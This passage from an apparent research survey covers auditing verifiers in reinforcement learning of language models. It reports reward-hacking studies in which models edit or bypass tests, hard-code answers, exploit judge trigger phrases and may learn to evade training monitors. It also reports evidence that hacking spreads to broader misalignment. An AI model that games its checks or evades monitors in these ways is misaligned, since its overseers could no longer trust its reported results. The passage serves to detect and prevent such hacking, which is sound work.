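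J doesn't fully predict how errors affect training, even when the errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In a code-generation experiment with J held at 0.3, false accepts lowered the final score more than false rejects did. The score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

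An auditor can estimate J for any verifier from labelled results. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is about 0.50. These values suggest that training with the language-model verifier would be slower, but they understate the risk because its errors are not random.

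### When the policy can trigger the error

Some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. Once a policy learns to write colons, the false-accept rate measured on ordinary answers no longer applies. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge approved stock opening phrases too readily, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

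The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic experiments with deliberately planted verifier errors. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that made the verifier accept an answer only half the time.

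Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the product of two quantities:

extra reward that the trigger brings × how often the policy already produces it

This explains the result for the unreliable trigger. If a policy already solves 80% of its tasks, switching to a trigger that earns reward half the time would lower its reward. But the same trigger would greatly increase its reward on tasks that it solves 10% of the time, so 50% isn't a safe threshold in general. An auditor should compare a trigger's success rate with the policy's honest success rate on the same tasks.

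A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy later. The weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with their panel on 76% to 82% of the untrained model's results, but by the end of training it was wrong about most of the medical criteria it newly credited. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

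The survey covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no study that trained an agent on long tasks and measured the effect of verifier errors, so applying these results to terminal or repository tasks requires some guesswork.

### Why studies of weak tests disagree

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran an experiment that Rajan had called for in the audit, training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems, once with weak tests and once with better ones. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time.

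The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. Zhang had decided in advance that a drop below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the 95% upper limit on the drop was 0.75. This is good evidence against a large effect in small models over short runs. It doesn't rule out a meaningful effect, because training improved the models by only about two points, and a drop of 0.75 would be roughly a third of that gain.

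The false accepts didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang extended the runs to 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the weak tests kept accepting them. In the largest persistent group, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from each other, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results. In its tasks, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. Because the model can change both, it can replace the target with a number it can reach, or make the test always pass. Checking the expression against the original numbers shows whether the model solved the puzzle.

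Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions were hacks, which stayed in the data because the researchers kept every solution that passed the test. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, later hacked in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

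The effect also depended on the proportion of hacks in the training examples. Khalifa and colleagues made sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B later hacked in about 19% of attempts after training on the 5% set and in about half after training on either of the others. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, but it reached that rate sooner when the set contained more hacks.

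Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 accepted the same one. The false-accept rate was identical, but the results were not:

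| Accepted wrong answer | Rewarded answers that were wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share averaged 16.0% over ten runs, but the runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so the average alone doesn't show a reliable increase. But with GRPO on sampled answers, as in ordinary training, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

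The reason is that one model handles all the problems, so an update from one problem changes its answers to the others. Suppose a fraction u of problems accept some wrong answer, the model is equally likely to give that answer to any of them, and the average pass rate is V. Where the answer passes, its reward is 1 − V above average, and where it fails, its reward is V below average. The net push on the answer is roughly:

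u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

If half the problems accept the answer, training makes it more common when the pass rate is 30% and less common once the pass rate reaches 70%. The formula is a simplification, and Li, Pandey and Chen found that other effects can be about as large. Still, when they gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

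Two repairs that remove the same number of errors can therefore differ greatly in value. In another experiment, the verifier had both kinds of flaw. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared led to a final accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the same number of scattered errors led to 90.9%. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

This would reconcile the earlier results. Each of Zhang's weak tests accepted a different set of wrong programs, so the policy had no single behaviour to learn. Editing the test file, however, works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code, and writing "python" worked on every arithmetic question. Li, Pandey and Chen present this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the errors were shared in those studies. The model also matters, because most of the models in Countdown-Code never found the exploit, even though it was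 available on every task.

This is another reason for auditors to start with shared grading software, because a flaw there reinforces the same hack across thousands of tasks.

### Harm beyond the task

Learning a hack in one environment can also change how a model behaves in others. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to hack in Countdown-Code hard-coded answers more often on ordinary coding benchmarks.

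Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, which Rajan cites, reported a more worrying kind of spread, from hacking to broader misalignment. The researchers trained a model only on coding environments they knew were hackable, which they chose from those used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model had already learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. These hacks had not occurred when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7. The study is therefore evidence that such spread is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary training set would cause it.

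The misalignment result seems to depend on the model treating its behavior as cheating, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment read like honest attempts. This difference is a reason to fix flaws that allow deliberate exploits before those that allow accidental ones, but it is untested because Zhang didn't test for misalignment.

### Watching correctness as well as reward

Even a thorough audit misses some flaws, so the training run itself needs watching, and the reward alone isn't enough. If the verifier never rejects correct work, then:

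share of attempts that are correct = pass rate × (1 − share of passes that are hacks)

Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while the share of passes that are hacks rises from 10% to 50%. The reward curve shows improvement, but the share of correct attempts has fallen from 36% to 30%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives when this happens. If the pass rate starts at 50% and 10% of passes are hacks, the share of correct attempts falls when the hack share rises by more than 1.8 percentage points for each point the pass rate gains.

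Measuring the hack share requires a stronger check than the training verifier, such as the held-out tests or behavioural comparisons described earlier. Running it on 200 randomly chosen passes at each checkpoint would estimate a hack share of 10% to within about four points. The auditor should also break the result down by task group, because an overall average can hide large differences. On the 77 problems Zhang had flagged before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

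A constant gap between the two checks is less alarming than a growing one. In Zhang's experiment, the gap was present from the first steps and stayed flat, which suggests the tests had always been too loose. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the gap opened around step 250, as the policy learned the shortcut. When a gap starts growing, the auditor should read the newly accepted runs before training continues.

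Runs that tamper with the tests but also solve the task are worth counting too, because rewarding them reinforces the tampering, which will produce a hack on a harder problem.

EleutherAI has tried to detect hacks even earlier, while they are still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, have the copy write the start of the reasoning, and let the original model continue. They then adjust the measured exploit rate for how unlikely the original model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the method underestimates the true exploit rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate does not mean the true rate is low.

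### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

A strong check can also correct the reward, but it may take too many resources to run on every pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which passes to check first when training with GRPO.

If k of the K attempts in a task's group pass and the rest all get the same failing score, the update reinforces each pass in proportion to:

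√((K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K × k))

In a group of 16 attempts, a passing attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is 3.75 when it is the only pass, 0.97 when eight pass and 0.25 when fifteen pass. A hack that is the only pass is therefore reinforced 15 times as strongly as one in a group with fifteen passes. The method checks whole groups in order, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has used the budget.

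They tested it on LeetCode programming problems with Qwen3-4B. The policy could replace the function that ran the tests, and the strong check was the problem's real test suite. Training started from a checkpoint at which 24% of attempts were already hacks and continued for 40 steps. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, and a failed attempt that compiled earned 0.5.

| Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
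|---|---|---|
| None | None caught | 53% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, in groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | Near 0 |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | Near 0 |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes removed hacking in all three runs within about ten steps. It also used about half as many checks as random selection, because the checking budget was a share of all passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks disappeared. A budget of 20% of passes was still enough, but in the runs with a 10% budget, hacks made up 40% to 45% of attempts at the end.

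The same targeted method worked in Countdown-Code. A random audit with a statistical correction for the unchecked passes also suppressed hacking, but models trained with it solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles. Checking every pass gave about the same accuracy as the targeted method, which needed only 28% as many checks.

An auditor can't also use these checks to measure how common hacking is. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of the passes selected by the targeted method were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% of those selected at random. Tracking the share of passes that are hacks requires a separate random sample.

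The method also relies on a strong check that is nearly always right. The only pass in a group may be a hack, or it may be the first honest solution to a hard problem. If the strong check wrongly rejects that solution, the penalty discourages what the training is meant to teach. Li, Wang and colleagues had reliable checks for both environments, and they haven't tried the method with an expensive or imperfect one. Their runs were also short and used small models.

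### What to do with a caught hack

The simplest response is to give a hacked run the same reward as a failure. The table shows why this may not be enough. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts in a group are hacks and the rest fail. If the hacks also receive the failure reward of 0.5, all sixteen scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Hacks that nobody checked still receive 3.5.

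Li, Wang and colleagues instead lower the reward as far below a failure as the hack had been above it:

reward for a caught hack = 2 × reward for a failure − reward for a pass

Here that is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. In the group with four hacks, this exactly reverses the update, so the hacks become less likely by as much as they would have become more likely.

Checking every pass and giving hacks the failure reward is the same as replacing the weak verifier with a perfect one. Even then, hacks made up 21%, 1% and 8% of attempts at the end of three runs. Repairing a verifier halfway through training therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will quickly unlearn an exploit. An auditor who finds a widespread hack may do better to return to a checkpoint from before it spread, or to penalise the hack for a while after the repair.

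Penalties are riskier when they rely on a fallible detector to identify hacks, because most of them may fall on honest work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that a policy trained against a monitor may also learn to evade it. The auditor should keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that evasion would show up as a disagreement between that detector and the monitor used in training.

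Penalties can still work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares them with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, in the hope that it will hack less once that instruction is removed. The tests used Qwen3-4B in a coding environment and a medical conversation environment. The best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, but results varied between runs and imperfect detection caused problems.

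Repairing the verifier is better when the fix takes little work and the verifier still accepts legitimate solutions, because this approach needs no detector during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixing the 18 leakiest test suites in Zhang's experiment would remove about half of the false accepts. They also report that better grading software for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering honest success.

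Published repair costs should be treated with caution. Gupta and Joshi put the cost of the 9 of 11 repairs in the first version of Rajan's audit at $3.60, but that version relied on the unreliable judge. A budget should count only repairs that someone has confirmed by running the tests.

Judges may also need to be repaired more than once. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained judges to reject the meaningless strings that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

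Dropping a task is the best choice when no practical check can tell a hack from a legitimate solution, or when the policy passes the task only by hacking. Little is lost in the second case, since the policy wasn't learning anything useful from the task. But dropping one task doesn't fix an exploit that also works on others.

Hacks in imitation data are the easiest to deal with, because the auditor can delete the examples before training. Khalifa and colleagues' results show that hacks are worth removing even when they make up only 1% of the data, and that the filter has to use a stronger check than the one the hacks passed.

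### Ranking the flaws

Four properties determine how urgent a flaw is, and an auditor can estimate each of them before training:

- *Reachability* is how easily the policy can find the exploit. The best evidence is the policy's own attempts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and ran the stronger tests on those that passed. The results predicted well which problems would produce false accepts during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Because so few samples will miss rare exploits, blind attacks by a stronger model are a useful addition.
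- *Frequency* is how many tasks share the flaw and how often the training run uses them.
- *Severity* is how far the rewarded behaviour is from the intended one, and how much harm it would do outside training.
- *Repair cost* includes testing the repair and any legitimate solutions that it blocks.

An exploit's priority should depend on both how many tasks it works on and how often the policy uses it on those tasks. Suppose one exploit works on 3,000 tasks and the policy uses it in 0.1% of attempts, while another works on a single task and the policy uses it half the time. With eight attempts per task, one pass through the training set would contain about 24 uses of the first exploit and four of the second. The policy also learns the same behaviour from each use of the shared exploit, so that exploit should be fixed first even though it is rare on any one task.

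The table rates flaws from earlier sections on the four properties. The ratings are judgements, and an auditor should replace them with measurements from the training set they are auditing.

| Flaw | Reachability | Frequency | Severity | Repair cost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run on the agent's machine | High | Every task with that grading software | High, since no work is needed | One shared change, then checks on each task | Repair before training |
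| Project history contains the fix | High, since models already use it | Most tasks from the same pipeline | High, since copying replaces debugging | Low | Repair before training |
| Judge accepts empty or stock answers | High | Every task with that judge | High, since training can collapse | Moderate, and may recur | Repair, then keep running strong checks |
| Payment test ignores duplicates | Moderate, through repeated calls | A few tasks | High for real users | One added assertion | Repair |
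| Tests accept assorted wrong programs | High | Many tasks, with different errors on each | Low to moderate | Moderate for each task | Repair the worst and sample the rest |
| Exploit found only by reading the verifier | Low, but uncertain | One task | High if the policy finds it | Varies | Repair if cheap, otherwise monitor |
| Timing varies at random | None, if the policy can't influence it | Speed tasks | Low, since it mostly slows learning | Low | Repeat the measurement |
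| Secure deletion can't be verified | High | One task | High, since data stay recoverable | No known repair within the container | Drop the task |
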